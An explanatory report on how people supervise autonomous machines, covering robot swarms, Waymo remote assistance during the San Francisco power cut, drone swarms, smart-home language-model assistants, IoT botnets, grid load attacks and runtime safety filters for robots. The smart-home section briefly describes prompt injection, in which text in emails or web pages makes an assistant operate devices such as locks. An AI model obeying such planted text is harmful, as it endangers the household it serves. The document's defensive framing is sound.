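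False information seems to do more damage than missing information, as it did in the swarm with half-failed robots. *IndoorR2X* (2026) used a language model to plan for small teams of robots that also received reports from sensors in the building. When sensors missed objects, the robots travelled further but succeeded just as often. False reports sometimes led the planner to make mistakes it couldn't recover from. Late reports did less harm, lowering the success rate with three robots from 92% to 87% at the longest delay tested.

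Some of these teams are slow enough for a person to follow. In *DynaHMRC* (2026), real robots without a central controller had up to 120 seconds to carry out each decision, and a complete task typically took more than ten minutes. Much of that time was a safety precaution. A supervisor could step in between decisions but would have to check the objects directly, because a model sometimes misjudged whether a step had succeeded.

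## How many machines can one person supervise?

A supervisor who has to check a robot only once every two minutes has time to look after other robots in between. Researchers in human-robot interaction call the largest number of machines that one person can control effectively the "fan-out", and they estimate it with a short formula:

$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{\text{time a machine can be left alone}}{\text{time each intervention takes}} + 1$$

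*Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming*, a survey by Hussein, Ghignone and colleagues (2018), uses a rearranged version of the formula for fan-out, the number of machines one person can supervise. It defines the time a machine can be left alone as how long a person can ignore it before its errors exceed some threshold. If a robot can work alone for 60 seconds and each intervention takes 10, the person can help six other robots before the first one needs attention again, so the fan-out is 60/10 + 1 = 7.

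With seven robots, the person is busy every second. The formula also assumes that the robots need help one after another, each just as its turn comes. If they need help at random moments, with the same averages, queueing theory gives an average wait of about 16 seconds before the person gets to a robot. Robots wait because several sometimes need help at once, yet the person is idle almost a fifth of the time because sometimes none do.

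Switching between robots takes time too. Hussein and colleagues cite research in which people needed up to 7 seconds to get back into a task after an interruption. If every intervention takes 7 seconds longer, the fan-out drops from 7 to 4. The survey counts the effort of choosing a robot and understanding its situation as part of an intervention, but a designer who times only the button presses will leave that effort out.

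### When every machine needs help at once

Waits for help are short when machines need it at random times, but they can be very long when a shared cause makes many machines need it at once. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles that each need two minutes of help every four hours creates 2,000 minutes of work in 240 minutes, enough to keep about eight people busy. If the company employs 20, its customers will rarely notice a delay.

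Now suppose a citywide event causes all 1,000 vehicles to request help within ten minutes. The requests still add up to 2,000 minutes of work, which 20 people need 100 minutes to clear, and the average vehicle waits about 44 minutes. Answering the requests as fast as they arrive would take 200 people, most of whom would have nothing to do on any other day.

The ratio of vehicles to staff is 50 to 1 on both days, so the ratio alone doesn't show whether a fleet has enough supervision. That also depends on how often the vehicles need help, how long each answer takes and how likely they are to need help at the same time.

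### What remote staff do for driverless taxis

Driverless taxis are the largest civilian test of this arrangement. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company had about 70 remote assistance staff on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is about 43 cars per person, although some of the cars will have been parked or charging.

These people answer requests from the cars' software instead of watching 43 screens. The software can use or reject their advice. This spares them hours of watching uneventful video, which people do badly, but it works only if the software detects that it needs help. If the software misclassifies an event with high confidence, as the Cruise car's did with its collision, it sends no request.

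Under California's rules, a remote assistant can give a car advice or a new goal, or prompt it to fall back to a low-risk condition, but does not drive it. Remote assistants and remote drivers must both be able to immobilise the car, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Some of Waymo's American staff could make a stopped car creep forward at 2 mph to get out of a traffic lane. The company told Congress in February that they had never done this outside training, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*. Tesla allows its staff to drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph.

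Tesla's limit comes from *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), an investigation of seven companies by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. All seven refused to disclose how often their staff intervene, which is needed to calculate the fan-out. Waymo's other figures do limit how much help each ride could get. Seventy people on duty around the clock work about 706,000 minutes a week, and the cars provide over 400,000 rides in that time. Even if the staff were never idle, they could spend less than two minutes on each ride on average. The cars must therefore do most of their driving without help, but the actual amount of help could be anywhere below that limit.

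Latency is another concern in Markey's report. Average one-way delays ranged from about 100 to 300 milliseconds, and Waymo's were 150 milliseconds for American staff and 250 for staff abroad. These delays would matter a great deal for remote driving, but when staff only advise the vehicle, human response time is probably the bigger problem. Remote supervisors in the Coventry University study took 13 seconds on average to respond.

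Remote workers' advice can also be wrong. Federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after a remote worker gave the car incorrect information. Every company had nonetheless assured Markey that its software would ignore dangerous advice.

### The San Francisco power cut

During the power cut of 20 December 2025, which affected nearly a third of San Francisco, Waymo's remote staff could not keep up with the cars' requests for confirmation at dark traffic lights. The company had introduced these requests during its early deployment "out of an abundance of caution", according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

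The fullest accounts are two filings to the state's utilities regulator, one by Waymo (2026) and one by the city, SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). Together they give this sequence:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| Noon | Traffic lights begin to fail. Waymo's cars have no notable trouble for several hours. |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the burning substation behind the power cut and find a Waymo car in the way. |
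| About 5 pm | Requests for confirmation rise well above normal, and answers slow down. |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out and meets a stopped Waymo car. It arrives 40 minutes late. |
| 5:43 pm | Dispatchers call Waymo about a car blocking a fire engine. Ten minutes later they are still on hold. |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service and speeds up the removal of its cars. |
| 6–8 pm | The city receives the largest number of reports about driverless cars. |

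Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted as needing outside help under the regulator's definition. Waymo argues that ordinary traffic or other drivers caused some of these. In over 96% of cases the car eventually drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the car in at least 63 cases, according to the SFCTA, the county transportation authority.

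These numbers don't show how long the cars stood still. A two-minute stop at an empty junction counts the same as a 40-minute stop in front of an ambulance. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that in January Waymo declined to give the regulator even the number of stops, citing trade secrets. It published the number three weeks later, but at a city hearing in March it declined to say how long the cars had blocked traffic.

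The power cut also overloaded the telephone line that emergency services use to get cars moved. City dispatchers made 31 calls to it, lasting two hours and 36 minutes in total, and spent most of that time on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. A firefighter standing beside a stopped car knew what was wrong, but the people who could help were busy with other calls.

Stopped cars can make a queue of requests longer by blocking other cars. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, noted that some of the taxis were blocking each other, so staff might have had to free particular cars first. Answering requests in the order they arrive can therefore be a poor way to clear a street.

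The city's records are also incomplete, because its workers were dealing with an emergency. The records list 42 incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It's also hard to separate the effects of the cars from the power cut, which would have disrupted traffic anyway. But the delayed ambulance is well documented, and the queue explains it better than any fault in the car's driving.

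### Changes since the power cut

Waymo now has an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic lights, and staff can mark a whole region as having lost power. Cars there no longer need to request confirmation, a Waymo manager told the hearing (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). This is a much better remedy than hiring more staff, because in the example with 1,000 vehicles, one decision would replace 2,000 minutes of work. But a mistaken decision would now affect every car in the region.

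California also tightened its rules. Since July 2026, companies have had to answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds. They must also direct their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official's message, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The Assembly's overview mentions no minimum number of staff per vehicle. A limit on response time is probably more useful than a staffing minimum, because a company can meet it with more staff or with cars that need less help. But the 30-second rule doesn't cover requests from the cars, so a company could comply while its taxis waited for advice.

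San Francisco has asked regulators to go further and require emergency plans that grow with the size of a fleet, and joint exercises to test them. In June 2025, the city's dispatchers had already spent 38 minutes on calls to Waymo during another emergency without getting an effective response.

The update for power cuts fixed only one of the problems that can affect many cars at once. On 18 November 2026, Waymo paused its San Francisco service again after several cars blocked flooded streets, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). A week earlier, California had barred the company from freeways after three of its taxis drove into a closed construction zone and another tried to pass police who were slowing traffic. The state called the cars an "imminent hazard", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving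 on freeways* (2026). Remote staff can do little about such mistakes if the software doesn't request help.

### Are driverless taxis safer than human drivers?

Waymo, Zoox and Tesla say their technology is safer than human drivers, according to the Los Angeles Times. The newspaper describes Waymo's cars as relatively safe and says they cause few significant injuries. Its analysis of federal data found that their crash rate per million miles was falling, but the number of accidents involving them in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 because Waymo put many more cars on the road.

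Raw crash counts are therefore easy to misread. The Assembly's overview reports that driverless-car companies recorded 927 crashes in about a year. Since 2021 they had reported 218 crashes with injuries, seven of them serious, and two deaths. Blame is often unclear. Rear-end collisions made up 58% of the crashes reported to California between 2018 and 2022, and in these the driver behind may have been careless, or the driverless car may have braked for no good reason.

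Deaths are too rare for a precise comparison between Waymo's cars and human drivers. About 40,000 Americans die in crashes each year over roughly 3.2 trillion miles of driving, or one death per 80 million miles. Waymo's cars cover that distance in about 20 weeks, so even if they were exactly as dangerous as human drivers, the expected number of deaths would be only two or three a year. Crashes with injuries are more frequent and give better evidence. Waymo's cars should also be compared with people driving on the same streets, since a taxi that stays off freeways avoids some of the fastest traffic.

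The cars may well injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do on ordinary city streets, but these figures don't prove it. Crash statistics leave out the harm a stopped car does, such as making an ambulance arrive 40 minutes late. They also don't show how much of the safety record is due to remote staff, because the companies won't disclose how often those staff step in.

### Guiding a swarm

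With a swarm, a person can address the whole group instead of helping one machine at a time, so the number of robots matters much less. Hussein and colleagues describe an experiment by Kolling and others in which people selected groups of simulated robots or used beacons to guide them in a search for objects. The number of instructions people gave didn't change significantly with the size of the swarm. By contrast, in a study of people controlling up to four drones, workload rose with each added drone, most sharply when people flew them by hand.

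Hussein and Abbass (2018) report in *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction* that in another simulated search, simple robots left alone did better than robots whose individual movements people controlled, but people were better at adapting to unstructured surroundings. This suggests that a supervisor should set goals and handle surprises while the robots steer themselves.

The timing of commands also matters, because a swarm needs time to settle after one command before it is ready for the next. Leaving it alone for a while can therefore improve the result, an effect researchers call "neglect benevolence". For example, ten robots heading west might need ten seconds to turn north without hitting each other. If the supervisor orders a further right turn of 90 degrees after only five seconds, the group can split even though every robot obeys. The robots that have finished turning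 will go east, while the others will go north if they drop the old order for the new one.

This complicates the fan-out formula, which assumes that a machine can tolerate neglect but not benefit from it. A swarm may do best if the supervisor attends to something else just after giving it a command. The ideal time for the next command is hard to find, because that requires calculating how long the swarm would take to settle after a command at each possible time. Hussein and colleagues suggest estimating it from the time since the last command, how closely the robots are keeping together and how well their direction matches the intended one. The benefit of waiting is not a reason to delay an emergency stop, because a scattered swarm is then usually better than one that keeps going.

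*Demonstrating Performance Benefits of Human-Swarm Teaming* (Hunt, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) describes a newer simulator in which five drones check 12 places for casualties after a disaster. Software assigns the drones automatically. As a drone approaches a place, its picture becomes sharper, and the person can decide early whether it shows a casualty, which saves the drone the rest of the trip. The score is the number of decisions per minute multiplied by their accuracy, so mistakes reduce the benefit of deciding quickly. Hunt and colleagues expect people to improve the swarm's score, but they published the design without results from human participants.

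Supervisors also need fewer or better messages. In Kelly and colleagues' simulation of 25 robots, the mixed form of control that found events fastest also reduced messages to the operator by 23.1%, because a lead robot could report for its whole group. No person took part, so the study did not test whether an operator would have understood the situation better. Kelly and colleagues cite other research in which sending operators more information, or even better information, slowed them down without necessarily increasing the number of tasks they completed correctly.

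### One operator and several drones

Armed forces have the opposite ratio to Waymo's. A single small drone can need up to six people to control and maintain it, according to The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, a reprint of a 2026 article from The Economist. They would like one person to direct many drones, and Ukraine is developing much of the software. The numbers in circulation rest on very different kinds of evidence:

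| System | Drones for one operator | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Swarmer (Ukraine), in combat | 3 | A reported success in September 2025 |
| Swarmer, in tests | Up to 25 | The company's statement |
| Nemyx (United States) | Several | A Pentagon video |

In Swarmer's combat group, the operator used one drone to find a target, and two others attacked it automatically. Another Ukrainian system, Pasika, flies drones to a chosen area, where they circle until the operator orders them to strike particular targets. A Ukrainian soldier who uses Pasika calls it highly effective against massed assaults but gives no figures. Some Ukrainian analysts think mature swarms of tens of drones are still two or three years away, mainly because the radio networks that connect the drones are hard to scale.

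A January 2026 video from the Pentagon's Swarm Forge programme featured Auterion's Nemyx. After the operator selected the targets, several small attack drones hit them in quick succession. This is some evidence that one person can launch a coordinated attack, but a promotional video doesn't show how often the attempt fails. It also doesn't show how one person would manage a mixed fleet of, say, drones, boats and ground vehicles, which move at different speeds and fail in different ways.

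The number of drones is a poor measure of the operator's workload. A company could truthfully advertise that one person controls 25 drones whether they attack one target or 25. With a single target, the operator has one decision to make, but with 25 targets in ten minutes, the operator has an average of 24 seconds to identify each one and decide whether to attack it.

Coordination can also make an attack harder to call off. Auterion's chief executive says that if one of the drones is lost, another automatically takes over its target. Diverting the nearest drone is therefore not enough to cancel a mistaken attack.

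## What changes when AI acts through household and industrial devices?

Driverless taxis have remote staff who assist them, but a house full of connected devices has no operator. The residents may be asleep or at work when software turns up the heating or unlocks the front door. Each device does one small job, and most are fairly harmless alone, but once software links them, one company's sensor can set off another company's motor.

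### One system made of several companies' products

Suppose a homeowner connects a doorbell camera, a heating control and an electric door lock, each from a different maker, to an AI assistant. From work one January morning, the owner tells the assistant to let the cleaner in and warm up the house for her.

1. The camera detects someone at the door and sends a picture to its maker's cloud service, which is software on computers that the maker runs or rents.
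2. Image-recognition software identifies the visitor as the cleaner and notifies the assistant.
3. The assistant, a language model on another company's computers, produces two commands: unlock the front door, and heat the living room to 20°C.
4. The lock maker's and the heating maker's cloud services pass the commands on to the house.
5. A motor turns the bolt and a switch starts the boiler. A temperature sensor registers the result, and the boiler stops at 20°C.

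In a typical arrangement, ownership and control of these parts look like this:

| Link | Who owns it | Who updates it | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera and temperature sensor | The household | Their makers | Anyone who unplugs them |
| Cloud services | The makers | The makers | The makers; the household can only disconnect its own devices |
| AI assistant | The assistant's company | The assistant's company | The company; the household can withdraw its access to the devices |
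| Lock and boiler control | The household or a landlord | Their makers | The household, if there is a key or a dial |

A household owns its moving devices but almost none of the software that determines how they move. Any of the companies that supply this software can change their part of it overnight, possibly without knowing what else depends on it.

Linking devices can also make an existing error much more serious. Suppose the camera's software mistakes 1% of strangers for the cleaner. If the camera only sends the owner a message, the error is a small nuisance. But if ten strangers ring the bell each week and the owner leaves the unlocking instruction in place, the door will unlock for a stranger about five times a year. The camera's maker may never have tested whether it is accurate enough to control a lock.

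### What a language model adds to fixed rules

Older smart homes run on fixed rules such as "if the living room is below 18°C at 7 am, turn on the heating". The owner can read the rule and know what the boiler will do.

A language model works from a description of the whole house. *What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?* (2026) reproduces an example of the text given to the model, which lists every room's devices, their current state and the values they accept. The bedroom light, for instance, is on at brightness 65, on a scale from 0 to 100. The text also includes instructions to answer only with commands for the listed devices and to return an error for anything else. An ordinary program can then send the commands to the devices.

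This lets people make vague requests. *SMH-Bench* (2026), a test of home assistants, includes the remark "The living room is a little hot", in a room with both a fan and an air conditioner. The expected response is to ask which one the person wants to adjust. Asking takes a few seconds and keeps the person in control, but if the assistant asked about every lamp, using it would be slower than using the light switch.

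The model can also combine devices for a purpose that nobody programmed. If the owner says "make it look as if we're at home", it might switch on some lights and the television and adjust the blinds. This is useful, but the owner can't check every possible combination in advance, as they could with a list of rules.

Many assistants also read emails, calendar entries and web pages, which strangers can write. Researchers have used such text to make an assistant operate home devices. A fixed heating rule doesn't have this weakness, because it processes only a time and a temperature. Owners can limit the danger by letting the assistant switch lamps freely but requiring confirmation on their phone before it operates the lock. A separate program has to provide the confirmation, because a manipulated assistant could send a false one.

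### How often home assistants make mistakes

Amazon's Alexa+ and Google's Gemini for Home brought language models into ordinary homes in 2025, but there seem to be no public error rates for comparing them. Published tests mostly cover research systems, many of which use small models that can run inside the home.

*Trail* (2026) tested three versions of the Qwen2.5 model in an imaginary home with two lights, a thermostat and a front-door lock. The largest version, with 7 billion parameters, tried to switch on a bedroom air conditioner that didn't exist. When a request specified an impossible brightness of 150, the smallest version passed that value to the light. An ordinary program can catch both errors by checking each command against a list of devices and permitted values.

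That check helps less with the lock. In response to another request, all three versions produced invalid commands that could leave the front door unlocked. If someone asks the assistant to lock up and a filter rejects the faulty command, the door stays unlocked.

It matters whether an assistant does too much or too little. *Leveraging LLMs for Efficient and Personalized Smart Home Automation* (2026) counts extra and missing commands separately, over 97 tasks. In its tests, an older assistant called Sasha often left out required commands. In *AdaHome* (2026), which used a home with 12 devices, an assistant called Harmony had a false positive rate of 37.8% because it read too much into explicit instructions and switched on devices that nobody had mentioned. The exact figures deserve some caution, because both results come from developers testing their competitors' designs, and AdaHome's developers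 used a language model as the judge.

Short commands are particularly hard for home assistants to carry out. People who live with an assistant may start by saying "set the bedroom heating to 19 degrees" and after a week say only "bedroom, as usual". In *PEC-Home* (2026), no model reliably carried out these shortened commands. Giving the models access to earlier conversations helped somewhat, but accuracy still fell as the commands got shorter.

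A household that gives 20 commands a day to an assistant with a 2% error rate will see about 150 mistakes a year. Few people will mind if the mistakes all involve lamps, so an average error rate is a poor guide to safety unless it is broken down by device.

Larger models would probably make fewer of these mistakes, and most recent assistants rely on large models in the cloud, according to *SCENIC* (2026). A household that uses one depends on an internet connection and on a company that can change or withdraw the model. A small model in the home can keep working offline, and the owner can unplug it, but it may be worse at interpreting requests.

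### Many small devices against a network

An attacker can do little damage to the internet with one hacked camera but a great deal with a million. A botnet is a group of devices that an attacker controls through malicious software. Attackers often use botnets for distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, in which all the devices send traffic to one target until it can no longer serve its real users.

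The best-known early case is Mirai, malware that in 2016 infected hundreds of thousands of cameras, video recorders and routers, mostly because their owners had never changed the factory passwords. That October, the infected devices flooded Dyn, a company that directed internet users to many large websites, with traffic. Many people could not reach Twitter, Netflix and other services for hours.

Newer attacks are far larger. In November 2025, a botnet called Aisuru/Kimwolf reached 31.4 terabits per second in an attack that lasted 35 seconds, according to The Hacker News' *AISURU/Kimwolf Botnet Launches Record-Setting 31.4 Tbps DDoS Attack* (2026). This was nearly six times the largest attack of 2024. Help Net Security's *Authorities disrupt four IoT botnets behind record DDoS attacks* (2026) gives an estimate of one to four million infected devices. If all of them took part, each sent only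 8 to 31 megabits per second, roughly the traffic of a few high-definition video streams, which a household might not notice.

The damage can also spread beyond the target. Help Net Security's *DDoS attacks can knock services offline before links reach capacity* (2026) describes floods of traffic that overwhelmed parts of internet routers and could cut off customers who were not targets.

On 19 March 2026, police in the United States, Canada and Germany acted against Aisuru, KimWolf and two other botnets. The operators had hijacked more than three million devices, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026). The effect of the police action is hard to judge. Cloudflare (2026), which shields websites from such attacks, stopped 130 attacks above one terabit per second in the first quarter, 805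 in the second, just after the police action, and 251 in the third. Cloudflare suggests that the fall may reflect the police action, but that doesn't explain the second-quarter rise. New botnets have also appeared, and one Mirai-type attack in August lasted almost 50 hours.

Cloudflare writes that a 35-second attack leaves "no practical window for human intervention", so its systems detect and block attacks automatically. Bainbridge had recommended automatic responses to industrial failures that develop within seconds.

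### Coordinated electricity demand

None of these botnets needed AI, and their devices only sent data. Connected heaters and car chargers can also draw a lot of electricity, and a popular app or assistant could switch millions of them on or off without infecting any.

An electricity grid has to match supply and demand from moment to moment. If demand jumps, generators slow down and the grid's frequency drops below its normal value, which is 50 hertz in Great Britain. A large enough drop triggers automatic load shedding, which disconnects some customers to save the rest of the grid.

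In *BlackIoT* (2018), Soltan, Mittal and Poor used simulations to argue that a botnet of air conditioners and heaters could disrupt a power grid. Huang, Cardenas and Baldick replied a year later in *Not Everything Is Dark and Gloomy* that the grid's existing protections would make a complete blackout very difficult to cause, but that an attack could still force operators to disconnect some customers.

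Many of these studies used invented test grids. Maksud and Lakshminarayana (2025), in *Load-Altering Attacks Against Power Grids*, instead used a model of Great Britain's grid published by its operator, with a total demand of about 40 gigawatts. They added demand suddenly in the zone near London and recorded how much it took to cross each limit. The table also converts their results into home car chargers, at 7 kilowatts each:

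| Limit crossed | Extra demand | Car chargers | Extra demand with 500 MW of batteries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal range (below 49.8 Hz) | 660 MW | 94,000 | 881 MW |
| Legal limit (below 49.5 Hz) | 900 MW | 129,000 | 1,174 MW |
| Load shedding (48.8 Hz) | 1,027 MW | 147,000 | 1,541 MW |

A single charger adds less than a five-millionth of the country's demand, but 147,000 of them together could leave some customers without power. The simulation also supports the critics, because the frequency recovered after the grid disconnected 5% of its load. Such an outage would be serious for the people affected but far from a national blackout.

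The attack would also be harder than the table suggests. Maksud and Lakshminarayana assume that the attacker already controls the devices. Each of the 147,000 chargers would need a parked car that wasn't yet charging, and the chargers would all have to start at almost the same time. The grid model is based on a plan from 2013, so its thresholds are only a rough guide to today's grid.

Batteries help because they can react within about a second, much faster than a person. Without them, the extra 1,027 MW triggers load shedding after almost two minutes, while 660 MW causes a drop below the normal range in about five seconds.

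Another protection is to stop the devices from acting at the same moment. If each charger waits for a random time of up to ten minutes, 147,000 chargers add about 1.7 MW of demand a second, which power stations can follow much more easily than if all the chargers started at once. British rules already require a random delay in new home chargers. The delay also protects against accidents, such as a faulty update that starts every charger at midnight. But if the delay exists only in software, a bad update or an attacker can remove it.

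The British government also plans security rules for companies that control large amounts of demand. Maksud and Lakshminarayana hope that thresholds like theirs will help the government decide which companies the rules should cover.

### AI in factories and power stations

Industrial plants have used automatic control for decades, usually with a separate safety system. In a chemical plant, a control computer might adjust the pressure every second, while an independent device opens a relief valve if the pressure reaches 10 bar. The device follows one fixed rule, so engineers can test it thoroughly, and it works whatever the control computer does.

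The main official advice on adding AI to such plants is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with eight other agencies from the United States and six allied countries. Operational technology means the systems that monitor and control physical equipment. The voluntary guidance states that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings, because they are not reliable enough and can invent facts.

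The agencies have fewer objections to AI that only gives advice. In their main example, a model predicts that a generator will fail in 30 days. If the prediction is wrong, the plant may replace a part too early, but staff have weeks to check. They have much less time if the model adjusts the generator directly, and the guidance warns that problems can escalate before operators notice. It therefore recommends limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a human is in the loop.

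Other recommendations are that plants be able to return to conventional automation or manual control when the AI fails, set thresholds in advance for doing so, and log the AI's decisions separately from those of people and other machines. CISA prefers systems that send data out to the model without giving the model permanent access to the plant's network, so that attackers cannot use the AI to get into the plant.

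Even advice can become a burden if most of it is wrong. Suppose one of a plant's 1,000 pumps is about to fail. If a model detects it but also wrongly flags 1% of the healthy pumps, staff get about ten false alarms and one real one. They may soon start ignoring all the alarms.

Industrial equipment also lasts much longer than most software. A controller may run for 20 years, while an AI company may replace its model several times in a year. CISA notes that older machines often lack standard data formats and computing power, and that AI may respond too slowly for processes with strict timing. The agency advises operators to ask whether a product can work without the vendor's cloud, and to insist on being able to disable its AI features.

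Long-lived equipment also has an advantage, because an old plant often still has manual valves and staff who can use them. But CISA warns, as Bainbridge did, that people can lose their manual skills when they rely heavily on automation.

### Devices that nobody supervises

A factory usually has a control room with trained staff. Many household devices have no screen to show what they are doing, and nobody has the job of watching them. A smart plug, for example, may have only a small light.

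Household devices can be exposed in large numbers at once. The Hacker News reports that the Aisuru/Kimwolf botnet captured more than two million Android devices, mostly off-brand televisions, often through networks that route strangers' internet traffic through people's homes. One such network, IPIDEA, enrolled devices through at least 600 Android apps containing hidden code. It also promoted apps that turned people's devices into relays without their knowledge or consent. In January 2026, Google disrupted the network and took legal action against its web domains.

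The owners could have reliably stopped their televisions' part in the attacks by unplugging them, but they had no reason to, because they saw no sign that the televisions were involved.

Unplugging a device isn't always safe. If a boiler is off in winter, the pipes may freeze. A lock that loses power may stay locked and trap people in a fire, or it may unlock and let burglars in. A mechanical handle on the inside avoids most of this problem, because people can get out whether or not the electronics work.

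Devices also outlast their software support. A heating control might last 15 years, but if its maker stops sending updates after five, security flaws discovered later will go unfixed while the heating works normally. If the control depends on a cloud service that the maker shuts down, the owner may lose remote control or even the heating schedule, although the hardware still works. A dial on the wall lets the owner keep the house warm in both cases, but the security flaws remain.

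### What European and British law requires

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers most hardware and software that can connect to a network, from baby monitors to industrial controllers. The UK's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022 is narrower and applies to consumer devices. It excludes car chargers, which have their own rules.

| | EU Cyber Resilience Act | UK product security law |
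|---|---|---|
| In force | Reporting duties since 11 September 2026; most other duties from 11 December 2027 | Since 29 April 2024 |
| Security at the time of sale | Products must meet essential security requirements | No universal default passwords |
| Updates | Support for at least five years, or for the expected period of use if that is shorter | The maker must publish how long updates will last, but the law sets no minimum |
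| Security flaws | Makers must report flaws that attackers are using | Makers must publish a contact for people who find flaws |

Under the EU rules, a manufacturer that learns of an attack on a flaw in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix becomes available. The manufacturer must also inform affected users, according to Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Incident Reporting Requirements Now Apply To Manufacturers*. This could help owners like those of the infected televisions, but makers of cheap, unbranded devices may ignore the law or be unable to reach their customers.

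Products sold before December 2027 are mostly exempt from the security requirements unless somebody substantially modifies them, but the duty to report still applies. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* (2026), a law firm's guide, adds that the duty to deal with flaws ends with a product's support period, but the duty to report continues. The maker of an old camera may therefore have to report that attackers are using a flaw without having to repair it.

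The British ban on universal default passwords addresses the weakness that Mirai used. It offers less protection against the newer botnets, which can also enter through apps that owners install. Both laws cover security, so neither requires a smart lock to have a keyhole or a heating control to have a dial.

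## What can keep a robot within limits when no person can react in time?

Engineers can protect people from a robot by setting limits beforehand, while they have time to think, and having a program much simpler than the robot's AI enforce those limits as the robot moves. This is much like the way a relief valve protects a chemical plant.

One reason to keep that program simple is speed. A few lines of arithmetic can check all 200 commands a robot receives in a second, but large models are often too slow for this. When Anthropic had language models choose the forces in simulated control tasks, it paused the simulator between answers because the models would otherwise have reacted too late. The other reason is that engineers can examine a short program completely, which nobody can do with a network of five billion parameters.

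### A simple controller in reserve

One common design has two controllers and a monitor. A complex controller, such as a vision-language-action model, normally drives the robot. The monitor checks the robot's position and speed many times a second. If the robot gets close to a limit, the monitor hands control to a simple controller that does one thing reliably, such as braking. Engineers call this a Simplex architecture, a form of runtime assurance. Feng and colleagues recommend runtime assurance together with hardware that blocks unsafe commands.

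The main advantage is that nobody has to prove anything about the complex controller. The robot stays within its limits however badly the complex controller performs, as long as the monitor, the switch and the simple controller work.

The monitor has to hand over control while the simple controller can still succeed. For example, a robot that moves at 1.5 m/s and brakes at 2 m/s² needs 0.56 metres to stop. If the monitor checks it every 0.1 seconds, the robot can travel another 0.15 metres between checks, so the monitor has to act when an obstacle is still about 0.71 metres away. If it waits until 0.5 metres, the robot will hit the obstacle even if the simple controller brakes perfectly.

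This design needs a simple way to reach a safe state, which a humanoid lacks because it has to keep its balance while it stops. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) found that engineers can assess the sensors and safety electronics around a humanoid with established methods, but it does not claim certified safety for the whole robot, because the stopping time depends on the balancing software and on where the robot is in its stride. Safety standards assume that people walk at 1.6 metres per second, so every extra second of stopping time adds 1.6 metres to the distance they have to keep from the robot.

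### A speed limit that depends on distance

A handover is abrupt, so engineers often prefer a filter that slows the robot gradually. One way to design it is with a control barrier function, a quantity *h* that is positive while the robot is within its limit and zero at the limit. If the robot has to stay half a metre from a person at distance *d*, then

$$h = d - 0.5$$

The filter enforces the rule that *h* may fall no faster than a constant *α* times *h*:

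$$\frac{dh}{dt} \geq -\alpha h$$

If the person stands still, *h* falls at the robot's approach speed, so the highest speed allowed is *αh*. With a constant of 1 per second, this gives:

| Distance to the person | *h* | Highest approach speed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 1.5 m | 1.5 m/s |
| 1 m | 0.5 m | 0.5 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0 | 0 |

If the AI commands a speed of 1.2 m/s towards someone a metre away, the filter reduces the speed to 0.5 m/s. It doesn't change sideways or backward movements. A robot that starts outside the limit and obeys the rule provably never crosses that limit.

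The constant must be small enough for the robot's brakes. With a constant of 2, the robot could keep moving at 1.5 m/s until it was 1.25 metres from the person, but it would then have to brake at 3 m/s², which is more than the robot in the earlier example can manage.

The proof applies to the distance that the filter receives, which may be wrong. Suppose the sensor overestimates the distance by 0.6 metres. When the robot is half a metre away, the filter receives 1.1 metres, calculates that *h* is 0.6, and lets the robot approach at 0.6 m/s when it should allow no approach. If the error persists, the robot will touch the person about 1.8 seconds later, still moving at 0.1 m/s, even though the program has worked as intended.

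Engineers can subtract the largest error they expect from the sensor's distance reading, but then the robot has to stop 1.1 metres from everybody whenever the sensor is accurate. Subtracting a margin of any size doesn't help if the camera fails to detect the person.

A person walking towards the robot can also make *h* fall too fast, even if the robot stands still. The filter in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) therefore predicts the smallest distance between them while the robot reacts and brakes, and keeps it above a minimum. It assumes that the person's acceleration stays constant for that short time, and adds a margin because people move less smoothly than that.

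### Keeping people and robots apart in factories

Factories already use a similar rule, called speed and separation monitoring, which is part of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots. According to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026), the 2025 edition adopted the method from an earlier technical specification, put the distance formula in a binding annex, and linked it more clearly to the reliability rules for safety equipment. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* reports that the new edition requires more than 20 safety functions, up from only a few in the 2011 edition.

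The formula adds up all the distance that the person and the robot can use up before the robot stands still:

$$S = v_h\left(T + \frac{v_r}{a}\right) + v_r T + \frac{v_r^2}{2a} + C$$

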